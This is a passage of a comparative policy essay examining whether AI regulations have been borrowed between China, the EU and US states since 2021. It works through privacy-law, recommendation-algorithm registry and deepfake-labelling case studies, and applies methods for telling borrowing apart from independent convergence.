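# Do AI regulatory ideas travel between China, the EU and the US? The evidence since 2021

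## The claims about borrowing between AI laws, and how they can be tested

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice makes another government more or less likely to make the same choice. Scholars have traced it in car-emission standards, chemical safety and privacy law. Since 2021 people have also asked whether it is happening in artificial intelligence (AI) regulation. The European Union (EU), China and the United States, where individual states have passed most of the binding rules, now have AI laws that resemble one another in places. Drafters may have copied from abroad, or they may have faced the same problem and chosen the same obvious remedy. The finished laws can look much the same either way.

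Labels on AI-generated content show how the apparent direction of borrowing can depend on the year one starts from. By 2025 China and California had both adopted rules that provide for two marks, one that people can perceive and one hidden in the file for machines to read. The Chinese draft came out in September 2024, the month California's governor signed a bill that legislators had been debating in public since January, which would fit a Chinese borrowing from California. But Chinese regulators had proposed in January 2022 that people who receive a deepfake should know where it came from, which would suggest the opposite. California, in turn, had passed a law in 2018 that makes certain bots disclose what they are. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought the 2018 law might have inspired the Chinese draft of 2022, but found no evidence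 on the point.

### Three bodies of rules

The EU has one general law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It sorts uses of AI into four tiers by the harm they could do, and it puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, building on an expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines and its own 2020 white paper. The European Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit, reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, point out that European standards bodies must turn the Act's general provisions into precise requirements, so anyone looking for borrowed details has to read the technical standards as well as the Act.

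In China the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has written a series of narrower rules, first for recommendation algorithms, then for "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other generated media), and then for generative AI services. A national standards committee, TC260, writes the technical standards that support them. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan call this a vertical approach and the EU's a horizontal one, though they stress that neither is purely one or the other. The CAC's algorithm registry, for example, serves more than one regulation. Jelinek (2024), in *Convergence despite differences*, expected a dedicated Chinese AI law by 2025. The legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and Conventus Law, a legal publisher, lists AI governance among the matters the amendments address.

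The United States has no general federal AI statute, and presidents have acted through guidance and orders. In October 2022 the White House published the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and a year later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, count more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies in that order. Jelinek warned in April 2024 that a new president could easily revoke it, and President Trump did so in January 2025. The binding rules have come from the states, especially California and Colorado. So for most purposes, the American side of a comparison is a state legislature, with its own procedures and archive.

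| Year | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act (April) | Legislature adopts the Personal Information Protection Law (August) | White House officials call for an AI bill of rights (October) |
| 2022 | French presidency of the Council proposes changes to the draft Act | Recommendation-algorithm rules take effect (March); CAC and other ministries issue deep-synthesis rules (November) | White House publishes the Blueprint (October) |
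| 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on the Act (December) | Generative AI measures take effect (August) | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 (October) |
| 2024 | Act comes into force (August) | CAC publishes draft labelling measures (September) | Colorado enacts a law on high-risk AI (May); California's governor signs the labelling bill and vetoes SB 1047, on the largest models (September) |
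| 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply (August) | Labelling measures take effect (September); legislature amends the Cybersecurity Law (October) | President Trump revokes the order (January); California enacts SB 53, on the largest models (September) |
| 2026 | General application date in the 2024 text (August) | Cybersecurity Law amendments take effect (January) | SB 53 takes effect (January) |

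### Brussels effect, consensus or separate models

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. In the de facto form, a company that has to redesign a product for EU customers finds it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two, so customers in other countries get the EU-compliant product even though their laws haven't changed. In the de jure form, a foreign government adopts a law like the EU's.

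Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to AI in August 2022, working from the Commission's proposal, and expected both forms for parts of the Act. Their reasoning varies by duty. Risk management and documentation are mostly fixed costs, so a firm that has paid them for Europe may as well use the results everywhere. Labelling only requires changing the interface, so a firm can cheaply label content in Europe and not elsewhere, unless customers elsewhere want the label or its removal looks dishonest. If that is right, the market is a poor explanation for the similarity between the Chinese and Californian rules.

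Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU AI rules into law. Chinese lawmakers had followed EU models on data protection, chemicals, toy safety, competition and the labelling of genetically modified food. US lawmakers had rarely done so, though reformers in California, Massachusetts and Maine had cited REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Siegmann and Anderljung expected US copying to start in the states and then spread to the federal government. They lowered their odds for China somewhat because the CAC had already written its own AI rules, sooner than the EU and probably stricter in certain respects. Their forecast predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which EU legislators reworked the Act and added separate rules for general-purpose models, so it is of little use for predicting whether the duties that now apply to the largest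 models will be copied.

Chinese officials have preferred to talk about shared principles. In March 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched the previous October, and listed its principles as AI for good, safety and fairness. Jelinek, writing in the state-run *Beijing Review*, went further and described the EU, the United States and China as converging on a risk-based approach. Jelinek is a fellow of a Beijing think tank and does not speak for the government. The article's evidence consists of the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that 193 countries adopted in 2021, the G20 principles that came from the OECD's, and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which all three powers signed. Officials on every side have agreed to the same broad statements, but none of those texts contains anything as specific as a two-part label or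 a numerical threshold, and the similarities that need explaining are at that level of detail.

The opposing view is that China, the EU and the US have three separate models. Chun and colleagues compare "three distinct approaches" and trace them to different attitudes to risk, competition and central authority. Journalists still favoured this account in the autumn of 2026: eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026) carried an AFP report on "three paths", and Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) described "sharply different approaches" on the same day. The account is hard to dispute as a description of whole systems, but it is weaker as an argument against borrowing, because a drafter can take a single mechanism from a foreign law and fit it into a quite different structure. Chun and colleagues themselves hold that the three approaches influence one another. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, who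 draw the sharpest line between the EU's design and China's, also recommend that other governments take elements from both.

Much of the disagreement arises because some people compare the laws' overall structure and find three models, while others compare their principles and find consensus. If borrowing has happened, it should be visible between these levels, in definitions, numbers, filing duties and the wording of particular articles.

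### Five explanations for a likeness

In 1992 the political scientist Colin Bennett compared the privacy laws of several Western countries and gave five possible reasons why the laws had converged: shared technical problems, emulation of other countries' laws, networks of experts, harmonisation by international organisations, and coercion by another state. Li and Chen (2023), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, find that such lists give a useful general picture but are less helpful for explaining how a country comes to adopt a particular model. For AI rules, the possible reasons reduce to the following.

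Borrowing means that the drafters of one rule knew of a foreign rule and took wording, a number or a mechanism from it. The political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguish learning, in which governments adopt a policy that has proved successful elsewhere, from imitation, in which they adopt it before anyone knows the results. Most early borrowing between AI laws would have to be imitation, since hardly any of the laws had results to learn from. Borrowing that runs in more than one direction over time becomes mutual learning.

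A common source is a third text or group that two governments each drew on, such as an international organisation, a standards body or a company that gives every government the same policy paper. For example, Chun and colleagues trace the AI Act's definition of an AI system to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, so another country whose law contains the same definition may never have looked at the Act.

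In theory, market pressure works through firms. Companies that already pay to comply with a foreign rule have a reason to want their domestic rivals to face it too, and a government that adopts a rule its firms already follow imposes little extra cost. The evidence for this is thin. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear reported case in which firms complying with an EU rule helped to spread it in this way. European companies under the EU's eco-management scheme allied with green groups to promote it, and the international standard ISO 14001 copied it in 1996. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for an American privacy law after the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, took effect, but it is hard to tell whether much lobbying followed.

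A government applies diplomatic pressure when it makes market access, recognition or a treaty depend on another country changing its law. For example, the EU permits easy transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and Japan raised its standards before it obtained such a decision. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that AI rules would spread this way, because that would take either an equivalence clause like the one for data or a law that applies widely abroad, and they thought both unlikely. The AI Act does apply to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so they were closer to right about equivalence than about foreign reach.

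Finally, independent convergence means that governments facing the same problem arrived separately at similar rules. For example, realistic fake video became cheap to make everywhere at about the same time, and telling viewers that a video is fake is a simple idea.

These categories overlap, because pressure explains why a government acted and borrowing explains where the text came from. A ministry that gives way to a trading partner may well copy the partner's law because that is the quickest way to comply, and the case then counts as both. Only independent convergence excludes all the other explanations.

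### Why connected cases cannot be counted separately

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies and drew conclusions from how often customs occurred together. Francis Galton objected that some of those societies might have borrowed a custom from one another or inherited it from a shared ancestor, in which case Tylor had counted one invention several times. Comparative researchers still call this Galton's problem.

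Suppose ten American states pass similar laws on chatbots. If legislators in each state worked alone, their laws are ten independent pieces of evidence that the remedy suits the problem. If most of them adapted one model bill, the laws may amount to only one or two. Statisticians have a formula for the simplest version, in which any two of *n* cases have the same correlation ρ: the set carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent cases. With an illustrative ρ of 0.6, the ten laws carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

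The OECD's AI principles show why the origin of a shared phrase can be hard to trace. In 2020 the digital-rights group Access Now suggested that the EU expert group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 had spread through the OECD, whose principles contain many of the same concepts and won the support of 42 countries. But the OECD adopted its principles only a month after the EU group published its guidelines, so the two groups were drafting at the same time, and influence may not have run only from the EU to the OECD. The G20, which includes China, drew on the OECD's principles for its own declaration, and EU legislators later took their definition of an AI system from the OECD. A phrase that appears in both a Chinese and an EU document might therefore have started with the EU's experts, the OECD's, or people who took part in both groups.

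Galton's problem also makes it hard to establish a baseline. To judge whether a shared rule was borrowed, it would help to know how often governments come up with that rule independently. Few legislatures have written an AI law since 2021 without knowing that the EU was writing one, so there is no clearly uninfluenced group of governments to count.

### What the records can show

Successive drafts are the most useful record because they show when a phrase entered a text. Explanatory notes and committee analyses can show that officials knew of a foreign law. A consultation reply from a company or a foreign government proves that drafters were sent the foreign model, but not that they used it. Interviews and speeches come closest to direct admissions of borrowing, but speakers' incentives affect what they admit. A Chinese official who mentions European practice gains some legitimacy for a new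 law, whereas a California legislator gains nothing by crediting Beijing. Open admissions will therefore over-represent Chinese borrowing from Europe and under-represent US borrowing from China.

The three archives also differ greatly in how much they make public. California's legislature publishes each version of a bill, together with committee analyses that summarise existing law and list supporters and opponents. SB 1047, the bill on large models that the governor vetoed in 2024, went through ten major revisions, which anyone can compare. The European Commission publishes impact assessments and the replies to its consultations, so Siegmann and Anderljung could cite what Facebook and Google had told it about the proposed ban on manipulative systems. The last stage of EU lawmaking is more private. Chun and colleagues rely partly on a podcast for their account of how negotiators settled on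 the Act's computing-power threshold.

In China, the CAC posts drafts and invites comments but mostly does not publish the comments. Li and Chen call reconstructing the history of China's privacy law "a daunting task" because the public has only restricted access to the legislative process. Some evidence is still public. According to Chun and colleagues, mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks all help shape Chinese AI rules, and the academics among them publish. Foreign governments also comment on some Chinese drafts through the World Trade Organization, which leaves a record outside China.

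Because of this inequality, a failure to find evidence of borrowing means less in China than in California. Suppose, for illustration, that borrowing is as likely as not before any search, and that a real borrowing would leave a visible trace 60 per cent of the time in California and 10 per cent of the time in China. If a thorough search finds no trace, the probability of borrowing falls to about 29 per cent in the Californian case but only to about 47 per cent in the Chinese case. Finding no evidence that Chinese drafters used a foreign text is therefore only weak evidence that they did not.

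### Five checks, and an example with numbers

Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a law resembling the EU's does not establish a Brussels effect, since the EU must also have helped cause the resemblance. They suggest looking at who acted first and tracing the specific path the influence could have taken. In practice, this means making five checks.

1. Order of dates. The first public draft matters more than the date of adoption, because foreign drafters can read a proposal years before it becomes law. People outside Europe were discussing the AI Act well before legislators had finished it.
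2. Access to the foreign text. Drafters need a translation, a common language, a visit or an adviser who knows the foreign law. Access can come quickly: DigiChina, a Stanford University project, posted an English translation of the Chinese deep-synthesis draft of January 2022 by 4 February.
3. Shared arbitrary detail. This is a number, an odd phrase or an ordering that nothing in the problem itself dictates.
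4. Admission by drafters. Ma Xiuhong, a former Chinese vice-minister of commerce, said that China had "borrowed many experiences of European Competition Law" in its antimonopoly law. Statements that plain are rare.
5. A domestic ancestor. If the country already had a similar rule of its own, the new one may simply continue it, whatever foreigners were doing.

California's 2018 bot law came before the Chinese deepfake draft and may have inspired it, but there is no admission of borrowing and no telling detail to support that suspicion.

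Arbitrary details provide most of the evidence in such cases, and a small calculation with illustrative figures shows why. Suppose two countries have adopted similar rules. Before reading them closely, an investigator gives borrowing a 20 per cent chance, a common source 10 per cent and independent convergence 70 per cent. (Pressure is left out because it concerns motive.) The investigator then finds either that both rules contain the same unusual number, such as a duty that begins at 1.3 million users, or that they share only a duty to label AI-generated content.

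| Explanation | Before | How likely the same odd number would be | After finding the number | How likely a shared duty to label would be | After finding the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 20% | 50% | 64% | 90% | 22% |
| Common source | 10% | 50% | 32% | 90% | 11% |
| Independent convergence | 70% | 1% | 4% | 80% | 67% |

Each "after" figure is the starting chance times the likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all three rows. For borrowing and the odd number, the product is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, the three products add up to 0.157, and 0.10 / 0.157 is about 64 per cent. The shared duty to label hardly changes the chances, because most governments worried about deepfakes would have thought of it anyway. The odd number nearly rules out independent convergence but leaves the odds of borrowing against a common source at two to one. Only evidence about dates and access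 can separate those two, for instance by showing that a company had given the same figure to both governments.

The result would disappear if the second country had already used the figure of 1.3 million users in a law of its own, because the figure would then be about as likely without foreign influence as with it. Changing 1 per cent to 50 per cent in the bottom row returns the three explanations to exactly 20, 10 and 70 per cent.

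Ten matching articles in a pair of laws are not ten independent pieces of evidence if the drafters worked through a single foreign statute article by article. This is Galton's problem again, within a single case, and it is a reason to give one unusual match more weight than a long list of ordinary ones.

### A known case: China's privacy law and the GDPR

The best-documented similarity between Chinese and EU law concerns personal data, and it predates most of the AI rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Data Privacy*, the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, and China's legislature adopted the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) on 20 August 2021, which took effect on 1 November that year.

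Li and Chen's strongest evidence is a passage about foreign reach. The GDPR covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. The PIPL covers handlers outside China that provide products or services to people within its borders or analyse and assess their activities. The EU language first appeared in the Commission's 2012 proposal, and the Chinese language in the draft for the legislature's first reading in 2020. DigiChina's *Personal Data, Global Effects* had noted the resemblance when the PIPL was still a draft. A privacy law doesn't have to define its foreign reach by these two tests, so the match counts as arbitrary detail. Li and Chen also looked for similar phrases in earlier Chinese legislation and found none, which strengthens the evidence of borrowing.

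Chinese drafters' access to EU law is also easy to establish. In 2005 a State Council office commissioned a team under the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua to draft a first bill, which mirrored the EU's older data protection directive in some ways. Another expert bill, in 2017, followed the GDPR more closely. Chinese scholars cited EU law in support of their proposals, though they also cited American law.

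Other similarities are weaker evidence of borrowing. The PIPL's general principles resemble the GDPR's, but many of them go back to the OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 and a Council of Europe convention of 1981, so a common source would explain the resemblance equally well. Both laws exempt purely personal or household activity, an idea that Li and Chen trace to a Swedish act of 1982. The PIPL's principle of good faith has a clear precedent in Chinese civil law.

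Li and Chen also mostly rule out pressure as an explanation for the borrowing. China sells few digital services to the EU compared with the United States. Neither side has seriously discussed an adequacy decision, which Chinese state surveillance would make unrealistic. Google and Facebook had left the Chinese market and were in no position to lobby. Li and Chen conclude that Chinese drafters deliberately used the EU text as a template, to gain speed and legitimacy for a law they had been attempting for well over a decade. They call this pattern "gravity assist", after the manoeuvre in which a spacecraft swings past a planet to pick up speed on its way somewhere else. They infer the motive from the text and the history, so it is less certain than the borrowing itself.

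The two laws nevertheless work differently. Independent authorities enforce the GDPR, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees their independence. In China, government departments enforce the PIPL, chiefly the CAC, which is also an office of the Communist Party. The industry ministry, the market regulator and the central bank also have enforcement roles. The laws differ even more on sending data abroad. Under the GDPR, a person's explicit consent can, in specific situations, justify a transfer without the usual safeguards. Under the PIPL, consent is required in addition to a security assessment, a certificate or a standard contract. The CAC sets the terms for all three, and the security assessments consider national security. Su (2025) notes that few other data protection laws require a similar assessment.

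The PIPL and the GDPR differ less on government use of data than is often claimed. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote that the PIPL does not restrain the government's own use of data, but Li and Chen read its articles on state bodies more closely and found that they require a legal basis, much as the GDPR does on paper. The two laws differ in who would enforce these rules.

Li and Chen expect the two regimes to drift further apart as China's security and sovereignty priorities replace the template. The CAC took a small step towards convergence in March 2024 by easing its rules on data exports, but it kept its own procedures central to the system.

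## China's recommendation algorithm rules and algorithm registry

Unlike the drafters of China's privacy law, the CAC had no finished European statute to work from when it began to regulate recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and ranks what each user of an app sees. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the debates on the AI Act, but the Act moved too slowly and China had to go first. The CAC published its draft on 27 August 2021 and signed the final version with three other agencies on 31 December. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022.

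The rules cover algorithms that generate content, filter searches or dispatch workers, as well as those that personalise feeds or rank items, so they include both ideological instructions for news apps and pay rules for couriers. No single foreign law resembles them, but drafters could still have taken individual articles from abroad, so the origin of each article has to be traced separately.

### Tracing a rule backwards

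Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has reconstructed most of that history. His *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) breaks the finished text into terms, concepts and requirements, and follows each back through four layers: real-world events, Communist Party ideology, public debate among experts and companies, and the ministries that write the rules.

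Sheehan used different evidence for each layer of the policymaking process. The Chinese term for "algorithmic recommendation" is unusual enough that he could find when state newspapers began using it and what they were complaining about at the time. A slide deck that an industry alliance posted in 2020 shows that the CAC had asked the alliance in early 2019 to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan also compared drafts with final texts and talked to advisers who had helped with the drafting.

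Sheehan acknowledges that most of the process happens in private. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation, and those willing to discuss their part with a foreign researcher are unlikely to be typical. The method also works best for ideas that appeared in the press before reaching the regulator. If an official took a mechanism straight from a translated foreign bill, there would be no trace of it in the newspapers.

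### The content duties and the dispute with Toutiao

In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, discussed the company's news app, Toutiao, in an interview with the business magazine *Caijing*. The app had become the most popular of its kind in China by letting an algorithm pick each reader's stories. Zhang rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief or should teach its readers any values. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied with an editorial that did not name Toutiao but argued that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

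The paper's website followed with three articles on consecutive days in September 2017, attacking recommendation algorithms for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and harming creators. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. In December 2019 the CAC issued rules requiring platforms to use personalisation to promote "positive" information and to adjust lists of hot topics by hand. A year later the Party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms in its plan for legal work up to 2025. The 2021 draft of the recommendation algorithm rules repeats the 2019 duties in more detail, and the final text hardly changes them.

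Every step in this sequence is Chinese, and the party's wish to decide which news people see explains the duties without any foreign model. Some of the vocabulary did come from abroad, such as "information cocoon", a phrase the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used in his 2006 book *Infotopia*. The rules do not contain the phrase. The closest provision is Article 12, on breaking up runs of similar content, which the CAC weakened from a duty in the draft to something it "encouraged" providers to do.

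### The delivery-worker article

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of food delivery in China, where the companies Meituan and Ele.me controlled 98 per cent of a market with about 6 million couriers. Their algorithms set delivery times so short that couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article spread across Chinese social media. Ele.me responded by letting customers volunteer to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as passing the problem to the customer.

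In July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, and seven agencies told delivery companies to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's draft, released a month later, included a provision on workers scheduled by algorithms. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* investigation and the outcry over it prompted the provision.

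The article protecting workers was already in the August 2021 draft, as Article 17, so public comments on that draft cannot have produced it. DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), shows this, and Sheehan's own chronology elsewhere is consistent with it, although Sheehan also counts the article among the CAC's additions between the draft and the final version. The final version, Article 20, only adds explicit references to pay, rest and holidays. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, list changes that the agencies did make after August, including a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, protections for elderly users and the removal of a ban on discriminatory user tags.

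The case for a domestic origin is stronger here than for any other part of the rules, because the dates fit and the people involved confirm it. Advisers also had little reason to hide a foreign source. American scholarship did contribute indirectly. *Renwu* relied on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying couriers, and they often cited American academics such as Nick Seaver, who developed the concept of "algorithms as culture". The American work helped researchers describe the problem but did not supply the legal remedy.

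### What the two registries record

The registry applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities", which in practice covers most large platforms. Within ten working days of launching such a service, a company must file its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to make public. If the filing is complete, the CAC issues a number, which the company must display. The filing website opened on the day the rules took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

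The CAC released the first thirty filings in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost nothing useful in them. According to its entry, the algorithm for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, adds up search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient", which an outsider could have guessed. But the CAC had also posted a user manual for companies, and its screenshots show that the regulator collects much more than it publishes, including the names and sources of training datasets, though it does not seem to obtain the code.

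New York City's directory grew out of a 2019 executive order. That same year, the NYC ADS Task Force (2019) delivered its recommendations on how city agencies should use automated decision systems. Jeff Thamkittikasem, the official in charge, published the first edition by February 2021. He explains in *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting* that agencies had to report only high-priority tools that materially affect the public. One of the 16 entries describes a model that picks about 3,000 of the city's 56,000 yearly child-protection investigations for extra review. Another covers the "growth model" behind teachers' ratings, which Sheehan attributes to the state education department but the city's own department runs.

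| | China's registry, 2022 | New York's directory, first edition |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies whose services could sway or mobilise the public | City agencies |
| When | Within ten working days of launch | Once a year |
| What the public can read | A short account of what the algorithm does and how | The tool's name, start date, purpose and function |
| What only officials see | Training datasets and their sources, use of personal data, a security self-assessment | The government is itself the reporting party |
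| First entries | 30 algorithms | 16 tools |

The New York and Chinese registries look similar but serve nearly opposite purposes. New York's lets residents check on their government. China's gives citizens a little information about companies and gives the government much more, and it excludes the state's own algorithms. Sheehan finds the same split across Chinese data law, which protects people from companies but offers little protection from the party-state.

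New York has since started to publish some of what the CAC collects in private. The latest edition of the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) covers 86 tools from 19 agencies and describes the vendors and training data. The office credits its newest changes to feedback from residents at four sessions in Queens libraries, so there is no sign that it looked to China. Chinese regulators later added a stricter filing process for chatbots, but filing remains largely a formality for ordinary recommendation algorithms, according to Bit Wise in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

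### Where the registry came from

The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found dates from 2016. A student had died after a bogus cancer treatment found through Baidu, China's main search engine, and the CAC ordered the company to change how it displays results (Davis, 2016, *Chinese search giant's model 'misleading'*). At a forum on the scandal, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm. Liu argued that without one, neither regulators nor the public could tell whether the company had altered results for money. In 2019 Liu called for companies to disclose their algorithms publicly. Sheehan reports no contact between Liu and the people who drafted the rules.

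The other candidate is New York City's new directory, which one expert pointed to during the CAC's consultations on the recommendation rules. At least one person advising the CAC therefore knew about the foreign model. The record doesn't show the same for Liu's proposal.

The wording points to a nearer source than either. China has long made people file records with the state for construction projects, published books and even the colour of a car, and in 2019 the CAC opened a filing system for blockchain services. Those blockchain rules gave a provider ten working days after launch to report its name, form of service and field of application. They also allowed five working days to report a change, and they told providers that were closing to cancel their filing thirty working days beforehand. The August 2021 draft on algorithms lists the same three items in the same order and sets the same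 periods of ten, five and thirty working days. (The final version changed the last two to ten and twenty.)

The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation also predates the registry, since the CAC used it in a 2018 document on security assessments. Matches in such arbitrary details suggest copying, and here the CAC evidently reused its own earlier wording.

New York's algorithm directory may have encouraged the CAC to publish something, but there is little reason to think that the CAC took the registry itself from New York. The registry's short public description of how each algorithm works, which Sheehan regards as new compared with China's older registries, resembles the entries in the New York directory. The August 2021 draft, published at least six months after the directory appeared, already asked companies for "content intended to be publicized", so the CAC could have borrowed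 the idea. But anyone designing a public list of algorithms would want to explain what each one does. Amsterdam and Helsinki had both opened such lists in September 2020, and Liu had asked for public disclosure before any of the three cities had a list.

Dated internal drafts would be the best evidence of whether the idea of public descriptions came from New York. Borrowing becomes much more likely if the descriptions appear only in drafts written after the expert's remark, and can be ruled out if they appear in an earlier one. Sheehan does not date the remark, and the CAC continues consulting after it publishes a draft, so the expert may have mentioned New York when the registry was already in the text. It would also help to hear from someone in the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, which appears to have drafted the rules, about how officials decided what to make public.

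### The right to switch off recommendations

Under Article 17 of the final rules, a provider must offer users either an option that does not target their individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches recommendations off, the provider must stop them immediately. Legislators elsewhere had proposed similar rights before the CAC did, and Chinese legislators had already enacted one, although *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary from the time translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, presented the rules as a world first.

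| Date | Where | Step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | China | The E-commerce Law makes sellers that personalise search results also offer results that do not target the shopper's characteristics |
| October 2019 | US | Senators introduce the Filter Bubble Transparency Act |
| October 2020 | China | The first public draft of the PIPL extends the option to marketing and information feeds |
| December 2020 | EU | The Commission proposes the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms |
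| June 2021 | US | Senators reintroduce the filter bubble bill |
| August 2021 | China | The legislature adopts the PIPL on the 20th; the CAC publishes its draft on the 27th |
| March 2022 | China | The CAC's rules take effect |
| October 2022 | EU | Legislators adopt the Digital Services Act |

The CAC probably took its opt-out from Chinese law rather than from the EU or US proposals, although both were public before its draft. The Chinese phrase for "an option that does not target their individual characteristics" is the same in the E-commerce Law, the PIPL and the CAC's rules. Article 24 of the PIPL pairs this option with a convenient way to refuse, and the CAC's article pairs it with a convenient way to switch off recommendations. Article 1 of the CAC's rules also names the PIPL as one of their legal bases. The PIPL was a week old when the CAC published its draft, which turned the law's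 requirement into a more specific instruction for apps.

The three versions also work differently. The EU's version binds only very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. They must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, though that option may still use an algorithm. The US bill would have let people switch to a ranking based only on data they had expressly provided for that purpose. China's version applies to every provider of algorithmic recommendations, and one way to comply is to let users turn the recommendations off.

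European influence could have entered earlier and less directly through the GDPR, which was the template for the PIPL and lets people object to profiling for direct marketing. But this does not easily explain the E-commerce Law's narrower rule on search results, which predates the PIPL. The best place to look for a foreign source of that rule would be its drafting records. The CAC's rules cannot have inspired the European option, because the Commission published its proposal eight months before the CAC's draft.

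### The AI Act's public database

Sheehan and Du considered the Digital Services Act the closest foreign parallel to China's registry because it requires transparency and audits for recommendation algorithms. The AI Act's public EU database looks more like a registry, since providers of many high-risk AI systems must register them there before putting them on the market.

No known record links this database to either registry. China's registry could not have influenced the original design, because the Commission included the database in its April 2021 proposal, four months before the CAC published its draft. New York's directory had been public for only a couple of months by then, and nothing suggests that Commission officials used it. However, nobody appears to have searched the Commission's preparatory papers for a connection, so this finding is weaker than it could be. The EU had its own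 precedent in the European database on medical devices, which a 2017 regulation expanded, and the AI Act takes much of its structure from EU product-safety law.

During the negotiations, EU legislators added a duty for public authorities to register their own use of many high-risk systems, which made the EU database more like New York's directory. By then the Chinese and New York registries both existed, so the dates no longer rule out influence from either, though legislators had a much nearer model in Amsterdam's list of city algorithms.

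## Labels on AI-generated content

Labels give a clearer test of borrowing than registries do, because China, the EU and California have all adopted them and their rules can be compared item by item. Labels can be open or hidden. An open label is usually a caption or a spoken notice. Companies put hidden labels in the file's metadata (descriptive data attached to the file) or in the picture or sound itself, as a watermark too faint to notice. Metadata is cheap to add, but a screenshot removes it. Watermarks last longer but cost more to build, and they can also fail. *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of the state's labelling bill, quotes industry opponents who pointed out that University of Maryland researchers had broken every watermarking method then available.

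### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

Chinese readers first heard about deepfakes largely through American research. Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited this research, beginning in August 2018 with a report on a Pentagon project for detecting fake video. In February 2019 an internet user nicknamed Face Change Bro put the actress Yang Mi's face into a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the clip went viral. *Beijing Youth Daily* cited a Carnegie Endowment video on deepfakes in its coverage. Two months later a legislative subcommittee announced an amendment to the draft civil code against faking a person's likeness, after "some ministries" had raised the problem.

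The first Chinese labelling duty followed another domestic scandal. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and critics complained about privacy and misinformation. That November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video that banned fake news made with deep learning and required a conspicuous label on "false audiovisual information". Services also had to stop transmitting any fake that lacked a label until one was added. Sheehan thinks the CAC probably rushed the rules out because of Zao, and finds the labelling duty vague.

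American legislators were working on the problem in the same year. In June 2019 Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, which would have required deepfake producers to embed a digital watermark and add a spoken or written notice. Congress never passed it. In October California restricted deceptive audio and video of candidates in the 60 days before an election, unless the material carried a notice of manipulation. California acted a month before China, but its law covered only elections, and the outcry over Zao better explains China's timing.

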